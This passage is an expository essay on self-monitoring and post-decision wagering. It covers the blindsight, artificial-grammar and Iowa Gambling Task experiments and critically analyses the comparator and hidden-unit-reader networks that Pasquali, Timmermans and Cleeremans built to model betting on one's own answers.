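# Supervised and unsupervised metarepresentation: does self-monitoring have to be learned through a secondary task?

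## Measures of awareness and the wagering experiments

Self-monitoring is a system's capacity to judge how well it is performing a task. A student leaving an exam, for example, usually has some idea which answers were wrong before anyone marks them. Psychologists classify this capacity as metacognition, or cognition about one's own cognition. It seems to require a metarepresentation, which is a representation of another representation in the same system, such as a witness's belief about how far to trust her memory of a face.

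Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2009), in *Metacognitive Networks and Measures of Consciousness*, distinguish two kinds of metarepresentation, only one of which has to be learned through a secondary task. A secondary task is about the system's own performance on the main task, such as betting on its answers and finding out whether the bets paid off. One kind of metarepresentation forms automatically, and the system needs training only to use it for betting. The other forms through feedback from the betting task itself. On their view, a bet that draws on the first kind is a subjective measure of what the system knows, and a bet that draws on the second is an objective one.

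The three psychologists, all then at the Université Libre de Bruxelles, made their case with small artificial neural networks that learned to bet on their own responses. They built the networks to reproduce three experiments on people, and did not claim that any of the networks was conscious. Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey of the University of Oxford had published the experiments in 2007. Their work grew out of a long argument about how to measure awareness.

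### Objective and subjective measures

In Scientific American's *Betting on Consciousness*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch gives the example of a viewer watching a cloud of dots drift left or right on a screen. An experimenter can ask her which way the dots moved and how sure she is, for example on a scale from 1 (a pure guess) to 3 (complete certainty). The question about direction gives an objective measure of what she can discriminate about the world, while the question about certainty gives a subjective measure of what she knows about her own mental state. Researchers use "type 1 sensitivity" for how well a person tells stimuli apart and "type 2 sensitivity" for how well she tells her own correct answers from her errors. A person can have high type 1 sensitivity and very low type 2 sensitivity.

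Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues (2024) explain in their review, *Consciousness Under the Spotlight*, that objective and subjective measures of awareness can both mislead. Good performance may come from unconscious processing, so an objective measure can indicate awareness that people lack. Subjective reports depend on how much evidence a person wants before she will claim to have seen something, so a cautious viewer may answer "guess" when she has a hunch. The objective threshold is the point below which a person can't discriminate the stimuli better than chance, and the subjective threshold is the point below which she reports no perception. Researchers who believe in unconscious perception usually look for it between the two.

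Evidence of such a gap goes back to the late nineteenth century, when Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow tested their own ability to tell apart two slightly different pressures on a finger. They rated their preference from 0 (none) to 3, then had to choose one of the two regardless. On trials rated 0, their accuracy was still well above the 50% expected by chance.

Zoltan Dienes and his colleagues turned this pattern into a formal test in 1995. *Gambling on the unconscious* (Dienes and Seth, 2009) describes it alongside a second test. Under the guessing criterion, people have unconscious knowledge if they perform above baseline when they claim to be guessing. Under the zero-correlation criterion, their knowledge is unconscious if their confidence is unrelated to their accuracy.

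The guessing criterion and the zero-correlation criterion can give different results. Suppose someone answers 100 left-or-right questions, says "guess" on 50 of them and gets 35 of those 50 right. That is 70%, where chance is 50%, so she has some unconscious knowledge by the guessing criterion. If she also gets 35 right of the 50 where she said "sure", her confidence doesn't predict her accuracy, and the zero-correlation criterion gives the same result. If she instead gets 45 of those right, her confidence does predict her accuracy. She then has some conscious knowledge by the zero-correlation criterion and some unconscious knowledge by the guessing criterion, in the same session.

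Both tests rest on the assumption that when people know something consciously, they also know that they know it. Higher-order theories of consciousness make this true by definition, since they hold that a mental state is conscious only if the person represents herself as being in it. Many theorists reject that definition. Dienes and Seth reply that whether a person is aware of knowing is of theoretical and practical interest whatever one thinks consciousness is, and that seems right for the purposes of self-monitoring.

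### Supervised, reinforcement and unsupervised learning

The labels "supervised" and "unsupervised" come from machine learning, where they describe the feedback a learner gets. In supervised learning, a teacher supplies the right answer to each example. A program might classify a scanned digit as a 3, receive the label 8, and adjust itself to come closer next time. In reinforcement learning, the learner gets only a reward or a penalty for what it did. A rat that presses one of two levers either gets food or does not, and is not shown which lever was better. In unsupervised learning, the learner gets neither kind of feedback. For example, a program might sort thousands of unlabelled photographs into groups of similar images.

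In their 2009 paper, Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans use the words more loosely than this. They attribute one kind of metarepresentation to "supervised reinforcement by the secondary task", a phrase that combines two of these regimes. They call the other kind unsupervised, although on their account it emerges without any learning.

### Knowledge in a system and knowledge for a system

A system that performs a task well must contain the relevant knowledge, but it may still need something extra to monitor itself. The philosopher Andy Clark and the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith argued in 1993 that containing knowledge is different from being able to consult it. In their formulation, what a neural network has learned is knowledge *in* the network without being knowledge *for* the network. Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali (2007) illustrate this in *Consciousness and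 metarepresentation* with a network that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton described in 1986.

A network of this type consists of layers of simple units. Activity passes from the input units through a middle layer of hidden units to the output units, and training changes the strength of the connections until the right outputs appear. Hinton's network learned the relationships within two families, one English and one Italian. Given a person and a relationship, such as Maria and "wife", it had to name the other person, here Roberto. Each person had a separate input unit, so the inputs for Maria and Victoria, for example, had nothing in common. After training, some hidden units responded to features such as nationality and age, although the network had received no explicit information about nationality. It had learned this distinction because people with similar roles in the family relationships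 call for similar treatment.

So the network carries information about nationality, and its answers depend on that information, but the information only helps it produce the name of a relative. The network cannot list the Italians or report that the English family is harder for it. It cannot even register that it distinguishes nationalities. Cleeremans and colleagues argue that the knowledge stays inside a causal chain from input to response, and that the network has no access to it *as* knowledge. They make a similar remark about a thermostat, which can be in different states but does not know that it can be.

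*Know thyself* (Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans, 2010) gives a second example, closer to the experiments below. When a network learns to predict the next element of sequences generated by a fixed set of rules, it develops hidden-unit patterns that mirror the abstract structure of those rules. The network can express its sensitivity to the rules only by making predictions.

In a 1992 book on child development, Karmiloff-Smith proposed a process that could turn the one sort of knowledge into the other. In this process, called re-description, a system represents its own internal states in a new form that it can use for other purposes. Cleeremans and colleagues suggest a minimal version, in which a second network takes as input both the stimulus and the first network's internal states, and uses them to decide, for example, whether the current pattern over the hidden units is familiar. With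 a small extension, it could judge whether the first network's answer is likely to be right. The network that does the main task is called the first-order network, and the one that judges its performance is called the second-order network.

### Knowing a thing and knowing that one knows it

Re-description may still leave out a person's attitude towards what she knows. Suppose a friend asks her which day the library closes early, and "Thursday" comes to mind. She can say the word, write it down or plan her week around it. In the terms that Dienes and the psychologist Josef Perner introduced in 1996, her knowledge is content-explicit, since she represents what is known. She may remember the notice on the door and be certain, or she may be guessing, or merely hoping it is Thursday because that would suit her. If she also represents this attitude, her knowledge is attitude-explicit. If her knowledge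 were only content-explicit, she would say "Thursday" in the same tone in all three cases, and her friend would not know whether to check.

Pasquali and colleagues hold that a system with attitude-explicit knowledge must represent the accuracy of what it knows as well as the content. They then claim that it can do so only if it has causal independence, meaning that it accesses its first-order knowledge from outside the chain of processing that produces the first-order response. Much of their argument depends on this second step, which goes beyond the distinction it starts from. Whether knowledge is attitude-explicit depends on what a system represents, whereas causal independence concerns how the representation must come about. One could accept the library example in full and still wonder why a metarepresentation inside the chain could not carry information about accuracy.

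If they are right, however, the problem of measuring awareness is tied to the problem of self-knowledge. Performance shows what knowledge is in the system, while a subjective measure shows which part of it has become knowledge for the system. The 2009 paper argues that performance and measures of awareness will diverge where re-description fails. Persaud's group used bets to look for this pattern.

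### Why bet?

Persaud (2009), in *Post-decision wagering*, gives two main reasons for preferring bets to confidence ratings. People may lack the motivation to say exactly how confident they feel, and betting money gives them a reason to. They may also understand the question differently, since words like "awareness" are hard to define and one person's 8 out of 10 is another's 6. Persaud cites a patient with amnesia whom the psychologist Édouard Claparède described in 1911. Claparède had once pricked her with a pin hidden in his hand. Afterwards she withdrew her hand whenever she saw him, but denied any memory of the incident. She said that one never knows who might be holding a pin only after persistent questioning, so how much she seemed to know depended on how hard he pressed her.

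Post-decision wagering measures awareness without requiring people to describe it in words. A person makes a decision and then places a high or a low bet on it, winning the stake if the decision was correct and losing it if not. An advantageous wager is a high bet on a correct decision or a low bet on an incorrect one. Ted Ruffman and colleagues had already asked three-year-olds to bet counters on their predictions about a story, but Persaud, McLeod and Cowey presented wagering as a general measure of awareness.

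Under this payoff rule, a person who believes she is right with probability *p* and stakes an amount *s* has an expected gain of *ps* − (1 − *p*)*s*, or *s*(2*p* − 1). Whenever *p* is above one half, this is positive and grows with the stake. Someone who cares only about expected winnings should therefore bet high if she thinks she is even slightly more likely to be right than wrong. At exactly one half, both stakes have an expected gain of zero. A low bet should then mean that she thinks she knows nothing, which is the basis for inferring unawareness from low bets. Dienes and Seth doubt that people grasp this reasoning intuitively. The claim that the method is objective has also drawn objections, including that people who dislike losing may bet low whatever they know.

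### The blindsight patient

The first subject was a man known as GY, who had lost conscious vision in the right half of his visual field after damage to his visual cortex. He has blindsight, which means he denies seeing anything in the blind region and insists that he is guessing, yet often guesses correctly what is there. After each guess he bet either £1 or 50p, according to Scientific American's *Put Your Money Where Your Mind Is*.

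In one task GY had to say whether a small, faint grating was present. He was right on 70% of trials, against 50% by chance, and Koch reports that GY bet high on 48% of his correct answers. In another task GY had to say where a stimulus had appeared. With stimuli too weak for him to see consciously, he was right 74% of the time, again better than chance, but he bet high on only 16% of his correct answers and 23% of his wrong ones, so a high bet was, if anything, a sign of error. With stronger stimuli he was right 90% of the time, and he bet high on 80% of his correct answers and 20% of his wrong ones.

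If the low stake is 1 and the high stake is 2, he would have earned 54 over a hundred trials with the weak stimuli. He was right three times out of four, so betting high every time would have earned him much more, 96. With the stronger stimuli he would have earned 150, and betting high every time would still have earned slightly more, 160. Pasquali and colleagues describe him as maximising his earnings in this condition, which on these figures is not quite accurate. The main change between the conditions was that his bets began to track his accuracy.

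A later re-analysis, *Absence of advantageous wagering does not mean that awareness is fully abolished*, argues that the chi-square test Persaud's group used does not allow for a partial link between accuracy and betting. Using log-linear models, which do, it finds compelling evidence that GY had some awareness of whether his decisions were correct. The weak-stimulus localization figures alone do not seem to show this, since he bet high more often on his errors. Still, a person can fail to bet well and have some awareness.

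### The artificial grammar

In the second experiment, healthy volunteers first tried to memorise strings of letters such as XMTVR. The experimenters then told them that the strings had followed a complicated set of rules, but not what the rules were. The volunteers decided whether each of a series of new strings obeyed the rules and bet 1 or 2 units on each decision. Scientific American's *Consciousness May Be a Sure Bet* gives the stakes as the equivalent of $2 or $4.

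The volunteers classified about 81% of the strings correctly, although few could say why a string did or did not fit. They bet high after 45% of their correct decisions and roughly a third of their wrong ones (32% in Koch's account). Betting improved a great deal in a second condition, in which the experimenters explained the rules and showed each string for less time to keep accuracy from rising sharply.

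The table shows these results alongside GY's localization results. The four middle columns give shares of all trials as Pasquali and colleagues reproduce them, and the last two give ratios calculated from those shares. The bottom row is approximate because Pasquali and colleagues extrapolated it from a published graph.

| Condition | Correct, high bet | Correct, low bet | Wrong, high bet | Wrong, low bet | High bets among correct answers | High bets among wrong answers |
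|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GY, weak stimuli | 12 | 62 | 6 | 20 | 16% | 23% |
| GY, strong stimuli | 72 | 18 | 2 | 8 | 80% | 20% |
| Grammar, rules not explained | 36 | 44.5 | 6.5 | 13 | 45% | 33% |
| Grammar, rules explained | 53.2 | 20.1 | 7.3 | 19.4 | 73% | 27% |

Before the volunteers heard the rules, they wagered advantageously on 49% of all trials, about what tossing a coin for each bet would produce. After the explanation, they did so on close to 73%. Their accuracy on the main task was, if anything, a little lower by then (about 73% against 80.5%), so better performance on that task cannot explain the better betting.

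The conclusion also depends on which criterion one applies. When the volunteers who had not heard the rules bet low, they were still right 77% of the time. If a low bet means "I am guessing", that is unconscious knowledge by the guessing criterion. But they were right 85% of the time when they bet high, so their bets were somewhat related to their accuracy, and by the zero-correlation criterion they had some conscious knowledge too. Dienes and Seth interpret the experiment as evidence of both kinds of knowledge. Persaud's group drew the stronger conclusion that the participants were not aware that their decisions were correct.

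### The Iowa Gambling Task

The third experiment used a card game that psychologists had been arguing about for a decade. A player repeatedly takes a card from one of four decks, and each card wins or loses money. Two decks make a profit over time and two make a loss, but the losing decks can look attractive because they pay larger rewards, though their penalties are also larger. Antoine Bechara and colleagues had asked players open-ended questions and concluded that players began choosing the better decks before they knew the advantageous strategy. Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked more precise, quantitative questions and concluded that players who chose the better decks did know the strategy.

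Persaud and his colleagues added a bet. After choosing a deck, and before turning the card over, the player staked a low or a high sum (the equivalent of $20 or $40) on whether the card would win. Players began to favour the good decks fairly soon, but according to Koch they usually turned over at least 30 cards from those decks before betting aggressively on them.

In a variant of the experiment, the players also had to answer questions about the game at every tenth trial after the twentieth, including how much they would expect to win on average from ten cards of a given deck. The delay then almost disappeared. The players' betting improved, but their choice of decks did not. Persaud thinks this explains the earlier disagreement, because asking about awareness can change the awareness being measured. Pasquali and colleagues hint in their 2009 paper that the questions about expected winnings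 may simply have given the players clues for a betting strategy.

The card game was also the only one of the three tasks that gave feedback after each bet, a difference that Pasquali and colleagues emphasize. When the player turned the card, she saw whether it had won and whether her bet had been a good one. She could therefore learn to bet high on certain decks as a rat learns to press a certain lever, without any view about how reliable her own judgement was. She also had to bet before seeing the card, and even a good deck contains losing cards, so a player who understood the decks perfectly would still lose some of her high bets.

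Pasquali and colleagues conclude that good betting in this game could in principle emerge without awareness. GY and the grammar volunteers had no such trial-by-trial lessons in betting. Before the experiment began, they already had whatever allowed them to bet sensibly once the stimulus was strong or the rules were plain, though they may well have learned it from a lifetime of other tasks with rewards and penalties.

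## A network that compares its input with its output

To reproduce the bets of GY and the grammar volunteers, Pasquali and colleagues needed a second-order network that could judge answers during a test without feedback. They therefore chose a first-order network whose errors show up inside the network.

### The autoassociator

An autoassociator is a network that learns to reproduce its input as its output. Suppose each input unit stands for a position on a screen, so that a light in the third position activates the third unit. Activity passes through a layer of hidden units to a row of output units, which stand for the same positions. Ideally, only the third output unit becomes active. After each training pattern, a learning rule measures the difference between the output and the input and adjusts the connections to reduce it.

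A small hidden layer can make it hard for a network to copy its input. *Tutorial 1*, by Fleming, Dumas and colleagues, rebuilds the blindsight network as a coding exercise for students of Neuromatch Academy, an online school. This version has 100 input units, 40 hidden units and 100 output units. Because the hidden layer is smaller than the input, the network can't pass each input straight through and has to use regularities in the patterns it trains on. It will tend to reproduce familiar kinds of pattern well and unfamiliar ones badly.

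Pasquali and colleagues use a winner-take-all rule to turn the output into an answer. In the blindsight task, the most active output unit is the network's answer for where the stimulus is. In the grammar task, the output units form columns, one for each position in the string, and the most active unit in each column gives the letter for that position.

Most networks need an outside source of correct answers, and without it they have no direct measure of error. An autoassociator's target is its own input, which is present on every trial, so the difference between input and output is still available during a test without feedback.

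### Subtracting the output from the input

The comparator network holds this gap in its hidden units, with one comparator unit for each pair of input and output units. If the *i*-th input unit has activity *xᵢ* and the matching output unit has activity *yᵢ*, the comparator unit has activity

*mᵢ* = *xᵢ* − *yᵢ*.

A positive difference means that the output was lower than the input at that position, and a negative difference means that it was higher. Fixed connections do the subtraction. As Fleming and colleagues describe their version, the connection from each input unit has strength +1 and the connection from each output unit has strength −1, so an input of 0.6 and an output of 0.7 give −0.1.

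The comparator units feed two betting units, one for a high bet and one for a low bet. Each betting unit multiplies every difference by a weight and adds up the results, and the more active unit determines the bet. Training sets these weights. A diagram in *Higher order thoughts in action* (Timmermans, Schilbach and colleagues, 2012), a follow-up by a team that includes all three original authors, shows fixed connections into the comparator units and trainable connections from them to the betting units.

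Take a network with four positions and some invented numbers. The light is in position 2 on both trials.

| Position | Trial A: input | Trial A: output | Trial A: difference | Trial B: input | Trial B: output | Trial B: difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.5 |

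The most active output unit is in position 2 on trial A, which is the right answer, and in position 4 on trial B, which is wrong.

Suppose training has given the high-bet unit a constant of 0.2, a weight of −0.5 on position 2 and a weight of +0.5 on position 4. The low-bet unit has no constant and the opposite weights, and both units ignore positions 1 and 3. With these values, the network wagers advantageously on both trials. On trial A, the high-bet unit gets 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15 and the low-bet unit gets 0.05, so the network bets high. On trial B, the high-bet unit gets 0.2 − 0.25 − 0.25 = −0.3 and the low-bet unit gets 0.5, so the network bets low.

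### What needs training and what does not

The column of differences in this example requires no training of the second-order network. It appears as soon as a pattern passes through the first-order network, even if nobody has ever asked for a bet. Pasquali and colleagues (2009) describe this step as "innate and unsupervised".

The weights in the example (−0.5, +0.5 and so on) must come from training. Without it, the betting units would receive the same differences but bet arbitrarily. The training is ordinary supervised learning. On each trial, the second-order network learns to bet high if the first-order network's answer was right and low if it was wrong. An answer is right if it accepts a stimulus that is present or rejects one that is absent, and otherwise wrong.

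The comparator connections are fixed, but the differences they produce change as the first-order network learns. An untrained autoassociator reproduces almost every pattern badly, so the differences are large on nearly every trial and give the betting units little useful information. The differences become more informative as the first-order network gets better at some patterns than at others.

The comparator also cannot detect a fault in the input, because it checks the output only against that input. For example, glare might make position 4 the brightest when the light is in position 2. If the autoassociator reproduces this misleading input, the differences stay near zero, and a network that has learned to bet high on small differences will bet high on a wrong answer.

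Pasquali and colleagues regard this arrangement as causally independent. The first-order answer depends on the route from input units through hidden units to output units. The comparator is not on that route, so removing it would not change any answer. Timmermans and colleagues add that the bet and the answer are based on different information. The first-order network uses its error only as a single number, the sum of the squared differences (0.02 on trial A above and 0.51 on trial B). The second-order network receives the whole pattern, including which positions were too low and which were too high.

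Timmermans and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of this independence. The second-order network sends nothing back to the first, so a low bet can't lead the first network to revise its answer. Each network also computes its response in a single step, whereas a person's confidence can rise or fall while she is still deciding.

### The blindsight simulation

Pasquali and colleagues trained 15 networks to locate a stimulus and bet on their answers at the same time. They then tested the networks on the training patterns, which stood for the strong stimuli that GY saw, and on noisier versions, which stood for the weak ones. They could have imitated blindsight by cutting the connections between the two networks, but then the bets would obviously have stopped matching performance. Adding noise to the input was also closer to GY's condition, since the visual cortex is where the brain begins to process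 input from the eyes.

The first four columns of figures in the table give percentages of all trials.

| Condition | Correct, high bet | Correct, low bet | Wrong, high bet | Wrong, low bet | Advantageous wagers, networks | Advantageous wagers, GY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added | 29 | 49.5 | 2 | 19.5 | 48.5% | 32% |
| No noise added | 50.5 | 29.5 | 4.5 | 15.5 | 66% | 80% |

The networks located the stimulus about as accurately with the noise (78.5% of trials) as without it (80%), but their share of advantageous wagers rose from 48.5% with the noise to 66% without it. In one respect this result is cleaner than GY's. He was also more accurate with the stronger stimuli, so part of his improvement in betting might have come from the task getting easier.

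In other respects the match is loose, although Pasquali and colleagues say that the simulations "closely capture" the human data. GY's change was much larger, from 32% to 80%. In the noisy condition, the networks bet high on 37% of their correct answers and only 9% of their wrong ones, whereas GY had bet high slightly more often when he was wrong. The networks' overall figure fell to about half because they bet low on so many correct answers.

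The version by Fleming and colleagues suggests how noise could do this. In their code, units without a stimulus are at zero during training and average about 0.011 in the noisy condition, while a stimulus can reach 1. Noise that faint seldom changes which unit is most active. But there are 100 units, and if the output doesn't reproduce the noise, the small differences between input and output add up to about 1.1. A betting unit with equal weights on all positions would then receive about as much input from the noise as from a full-strength stimulus missing from the output. The bets could therefore shift a great deal while the answers stayed the same. Their network differs from the original in several ways, so this mechanism is plausible but not established.

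Timmermans and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion when they re-ran the simulation with a test after each of 150 training blocks. At first the networks could not detect anything. By around block 30 they had begun to, and their ability to tell their own right answers from their wrong ones was at its highest. They also bet high very readily. Both the ability and the readiness to bet high then declined. With the extra noise, the networks could still tell right answers from wrong ones but had become very reluctant to bet high. Timmermans and colleagues accept that this differs from GY's wagers, which look more like a loss of the ability itself. They cite work by Overgaard and colleagues, who used scales with more gradations than a high or low bet. The results suggested that patients with blindsight keep some of this ability and are just very cautious.

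Pasquali and colleagues concede that betting in this simulation still depends on the content of the task, even though the comparator stands outside the first-order chain. The networks learned to bet while learning to locate the stimuli, and the test used those same stimuli, with or without noise. A betting unit could therefore learn facts that are useful only in this task. For example, if the autoassociator reproduced position 17 poorly, a betting unit could learn to treat any difference there as a bad sign. People don't seem to be limited in this way, since someone who has learned when to trust her eyesight doesn't have to learn it again for every new object.

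### The grammar simulation

For the grammar task, Pasquali and colleagues wanted a second-order network that could bet on material it had never encountered, so they first trained both networks on random patterns. The first-order network learned from only half of these patterns, which presumably gave the betting units examples of both good and bad reproduction. The betting units learned to bet high when the first-order input and output matched and low when they did not.

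The experimenters then reset all the first-order connections to their initial state, which erased whatever the first-order network had learned, and froze the second-order connections for the rest of the simulation. The first-order network began to learn grammatical strings only after this. It then had to classify new strings, while the second-order network bet on its answers.

This makes it much harder to explain good betting by memorised links between particular patterns and bets. The betting units had never received a difference pattern from a grammatical string, and the first-order network that would now produce those patterns had restarted from scratch. If the bets still tracked accuracy, the betting units must have learned something about matches in general. Pasquali and colleagues treat the random patterns as a stand-in for childhood experience with many different tasks.

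The simulation shows transfer only to new patterns in the same format. Because the betting weights were frozen, the strings had to be presented on the same array of units as the random patterns. The simulation therefore does not show, for example, that a network trained to bet on visual input could also bet on auditory input.

Pasquali and colleagues couldn't explain the grammar to a network, as Persaud's group had to volunteers, so they varied the length of training instead. They trained 15 networks for three blocks to represent volunteers who had not heard the rules, and another 15 for twelve blocks to represent volunteers who had.

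| Condition | Correct, high bet | Correct, low bet | Wrong, high bet | Wrong, low bet | Advantageous wagers, networks | Advantageous wagers, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short training | 36.5 | 35.5 | 8.5 | 19.5 | 56% | 49% |
| Long training | 63.5 | 34.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 65% | 73% |

After short training, the networks classified 72% of the strings correctly and wagered advantageously on 56% of trials. After long training, they classified 98% correctly and wagered advantageously on 65% of trials. Pasquali and colleagues conclude that the networks failed to wager advantageously after short training but succeeded after long training.

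The rise in advantageous wagers from 56% to 65% with long training doesn't by itself show that self-monitoring improved. When a network is right 98% of the time, almost every high bet is advantageous, so the share of advantageous wagers is close to the share of high bets, here 64%. Random bets that were high just as often would have been advantageous on about 63% of trials. Any estimate of how well these networks distinguished right answers from wrong ones also depends on the 2% of trials where they made a mistake.

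Comparing the networks with people is also difficult. Pasquali and colleagues left out the shorter viewing time that had kept the volunteers' accuracy from rising, so in their networks the answers and the bets improved together. They therefore declined to compare the long-training results with the volunteers' in their 2009 paper, although the 2010 paper shows the two side by side.

Better evidence comes from Timmermans and colleagues, who repeated the simulation with a test after every block. During training, the second-order network got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, though less steeply than the first-order network got better at classifying strings. *What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning*, a later review, takes the original simulations as support for the idea that higher-order representations gradually improve as the first-order system learns. In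 the grammar simulation, the improvement has to come from the first-order network, because the betting weights no longer change. As the autoassociator gets better at grammatical strings, the betting units receive clearer differences.

After long training, the networks were almost always right, yet they bet low on about a third of trials. Betting high every time would have produced more advantageous wagers in all four conditions of the two simulations. In the grammar task, the preliminary training may be partly responsible. An autoassociator would naturally reject an ungrammatical string by reproducing it badly. This rejection is correct, but it leaves large differences between input and output, and the betting units had learned from the random patterns to bet low when the two did not match. On this reading, the second-order network's bets reflected how accurately the string was reproduced,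 which is not always the same as whether the answer was right.

### A limit of the weighted sum

The difference pattern fully describes how the output differed from the input, but the network may not be able to use that description because the betting units can only add up weighted differences.

Suppose that on a trial C of the four-unit example, the light is in position 4. The input is (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.8) and the output is (0.0, 0.6, 0.1, 0.3), so the network wrongly answers "position 2". The differences are (0.1, −0.5, 0.0, 0.5), which are those of trial B with every sign reversed. The high-bet unit gets 0.2 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.7 and the low-bet unit gets −0.5, so the network bets high on a mistake as large as the one it detected on trial B. The gap in favour of the high bet is even larger than it would be after a perfect reproduction, when the two units would get 0.2 and 0.

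Different weights would not solve the problem. Let *f*(*m*) be the high-bet unit's total minus the low-bet unit's total, so that the network bets high when *f* is above zero. Since both totals are weighted sums, *f* is a constant *b* plus a weighted sum of the differences:

*f*(*m*) = *b* + *w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + … + *wₙmₙ*.

For any error pattern *e*, reversing all the signs reverses the weighted part and leaves the constant alone. The weighted parts then cancel when the two scores are added:

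*f*(*e*) + *f*(−*e*) = 2*b* = 2*f*(0).

In the example, trial B scores −0.8 and trial C scores 1.2. These add up to 0.4, which is twice the zero-error score of 0.2. If a perfect reproduction gets a high bet, *f*(0) is above zero, so *f*(*e*) and *f*(−*e*) can't both be below zero. At least one of the two errors must get a high bet, however large the errors are.

The published design appears to have this limit. Pasquali and colleagues write that the second-order network uses "a weighted sum of these signed errors", and the diagram by Timmermans and colleagues shows the comparator units feeding directly into the betting units. The betting units convert their totals to values between 0 and 1, but applying the same increasing function to both totals doesn't change which is larger. Applying the usual S-shaped function to each difference before it leaves the comparator wouldn't help either. That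 function is symmetric about its midpoint, so the mirror-image scores would still average out to the score for zero error.

The limit doesn't apply to some kinds of mistake. If the network misses a faint light, the output is lower than the input at the light's position, so the difference there is positive. Equal negative weights on all positions would lead to low bets on all sufficiently large misses. The same weights would push the network towards a high bet when it reports a light that isn't there, because the difference is then negative. They wouldn't help with trials B and C, where the shortfall in one position cancels the excess in the other. To bet low on mistaking position 2 for position 4, the network needs unequal weights, which make it bet high on the opposite mistake.

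The limit also allows a rough check on the simulations. If every error had an equally common mirror image, and a perfect reproduction earned a high bet, the networks would have bet high on at least half of their wrong answers. They bet high on 9% to 30% of them across the four conditions. So either their errors were mostly in one direction, as misses are, or they would have bet low even on a perfect reproduction, which is conceivable given their general tendency to bet low. In the first case, the bets worked because the betting units had learned which direction errors usually took. The betting would work on a new task only if errors there were mostly in the same direction.

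Pasquali and colleagues' claim that the second-order network learns to judge accuracy independently of the first-order task is therefore hard to accept without qualification. The comparator pattern contains the size of the error, but a weighted sum can't extract it. The betting units can't even compute the sum of squares, the single number that the first-order network uses in its own training.

The student version by Fleming and colleagues avoids the problem, apparently without aiming to. Their code puts an extra layer of trained units between the differences and the bet, each of which responds only when its weighted total is positive. One unit can respond when position 2 falls short and another when position 4 does, and both can push towards a low bet. But the extra layer is a trained re-description of the differences, which makes it harder to separate what forms automatically from what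 the network learns. The code also teaches the network to bet high when the stimulus is strong, whether or not the first-order answer is right, so its bets don't directly test self-monitoring.

A simpler repair, described in a note in the same code, would keep that line intact and feed the second-order network the squared difference for each unit. Squaring removes the sign, so trials B and C would produce identical patterns and the network could bet low on both. Like subtraction, squaring needs no training, and Pasquali and colleagues say that many functions other than their comparator could provide causal independence.

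## A network that learns self-monitoring by betting

The comparator works only if the input already contains the right answer. In the Iowa Gambling Task, a player finds out whether a card wins only after choosing a deck and placing a bet, so an autoassociator would have no answer to reproduce and a comparator would have nothing to compare. For this task, Pasquali and colleagues used a hidden-unit reader, a second-order network whose input is the first-order network's hidden-unit activity and which learns when to bet high from the results of its bets. Cleeremans and colleagues had already tried this design on a digit-recognition task in 2007, alongside another network that only learned to reproduce first-order states.

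### From hidden activity to a bet

The two networks calculate an answer and a bet in four steps:

*h* = *s*(*Ax*)

*y* = *s*(*Bh*)

*r* = *s*(*Ch*)

*z* = *s*(*Dr*)

Here *x* is the list of input activities, *h* the first-order hidden activities and *y* the first-order outputs. The most active output determines the answer. The reader has its own hidden activities, *r*, and two betting activities, *z*. The capital letters are connection strengths, so *Ax* gives the weighted sums of the inputs that reach the hidden units. The usual S-shaped function, *s*, turns each sum into a number between 0 and 1. As in the comparator network, the more active betting unit determines the bet.

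Training changes the second-order network after each bet. Suppose the first-order network picks a deck, the high-bet unit has an activity of 0.7 and the low-bet unit 0.3, and the card loses. A low bet would have been right, so the targets are 0 for the high-bet unit and 1 for the low-bet unit. The learning rule, backpropagation, lowers the weights of the connections into the high-bet unit, especially those from the most active second-order hidden units, because they influenced it most. It raises the weights of the connections into the low-bet unit in the same way. It then calculates how far each second-order hidden unit pushed the network towards the high bet, and adjusts that unit's connections from the first-order hidden units so that the unit will push less when a similar pattern recurs.

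In the standard form of the rule, a connection into a betting unit changes by the product of the learning rate, the error (0.7), the slope of the S-shaped function at that point (0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21), and the activity of the sending unit. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a sending unit at 0.8, the connection into the high-bet unit falls by about 0.012. The network may need many such losses before it bets low on this pattern. Pasquali and colleagues could change the reader's learning rate without affecting deck choice, so the betting errors apparently don't retrain the first-order network.

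The reader has no fixed comparison built in. Before training, it responds arbitrarily to the first-order hidden units, so it has to learn any useful re-description of them from the betting task.

Unlike the comparator, which misses faults in the input, the reader misses faults that arise between the hidden units and the answer. For example, if damage to those connections made a digit network answer "3" whenever it was shown an 8, the hidden pattern for 8 would stay the same, so a trained reader would keep betting high until enough losses had retrained it.

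### The digit network

The first-order network in the 2007 simulation had 7 input units for the shape of a digit on a digital watch, 100 hidden units and 10 output units, one for each digit. The reader had another 100 hidden units and two betting units. Cleeremans and colleagues averaged the results of 10 networks over 200 epochs, or rounds of training. They gave the reader a learning rate of 0.1 in a "high awareness" condition and 10⁻⁷ in a "low awareness" condition.

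The first-order network improved gradually, but the betting got worse at first. By about epoch 40, only half of the bets were advantageous, which is chance level. After that, the betting improved.

Cleeremans and colleagues explain this by a change of strategy. Early in training, the first-order network misidentified most digits and the reader mainly bet low. Later, as the answers became more accurate, the reader mainly bet high. Around epoch 40, the first-order network was right half the time and neither strategy worked, so they call this the reader's "most doubtful moment". They suggest that the reader then moved away from safe, low bets and began learning to use the hidden-unit patterns to tell right answers from wrong ones.

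But the betting would follow the same curve if the reader never found any such way. Let *p* be the share of first-order answers that are correct, *H* the share of correct answers that get a high bet, and *F* the share of wrong answers that get a high bet. The share of advantageous wagers is then

*W* = *pH* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *F*).

The table compares two invented readers. One ignores the hidden-unit patterns and always makes whichever bet would have been right more often recently. It needs only a constant in each betting unit to do this. The other distinguishes right answers from wrong ones fairly well, betting high on 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones.

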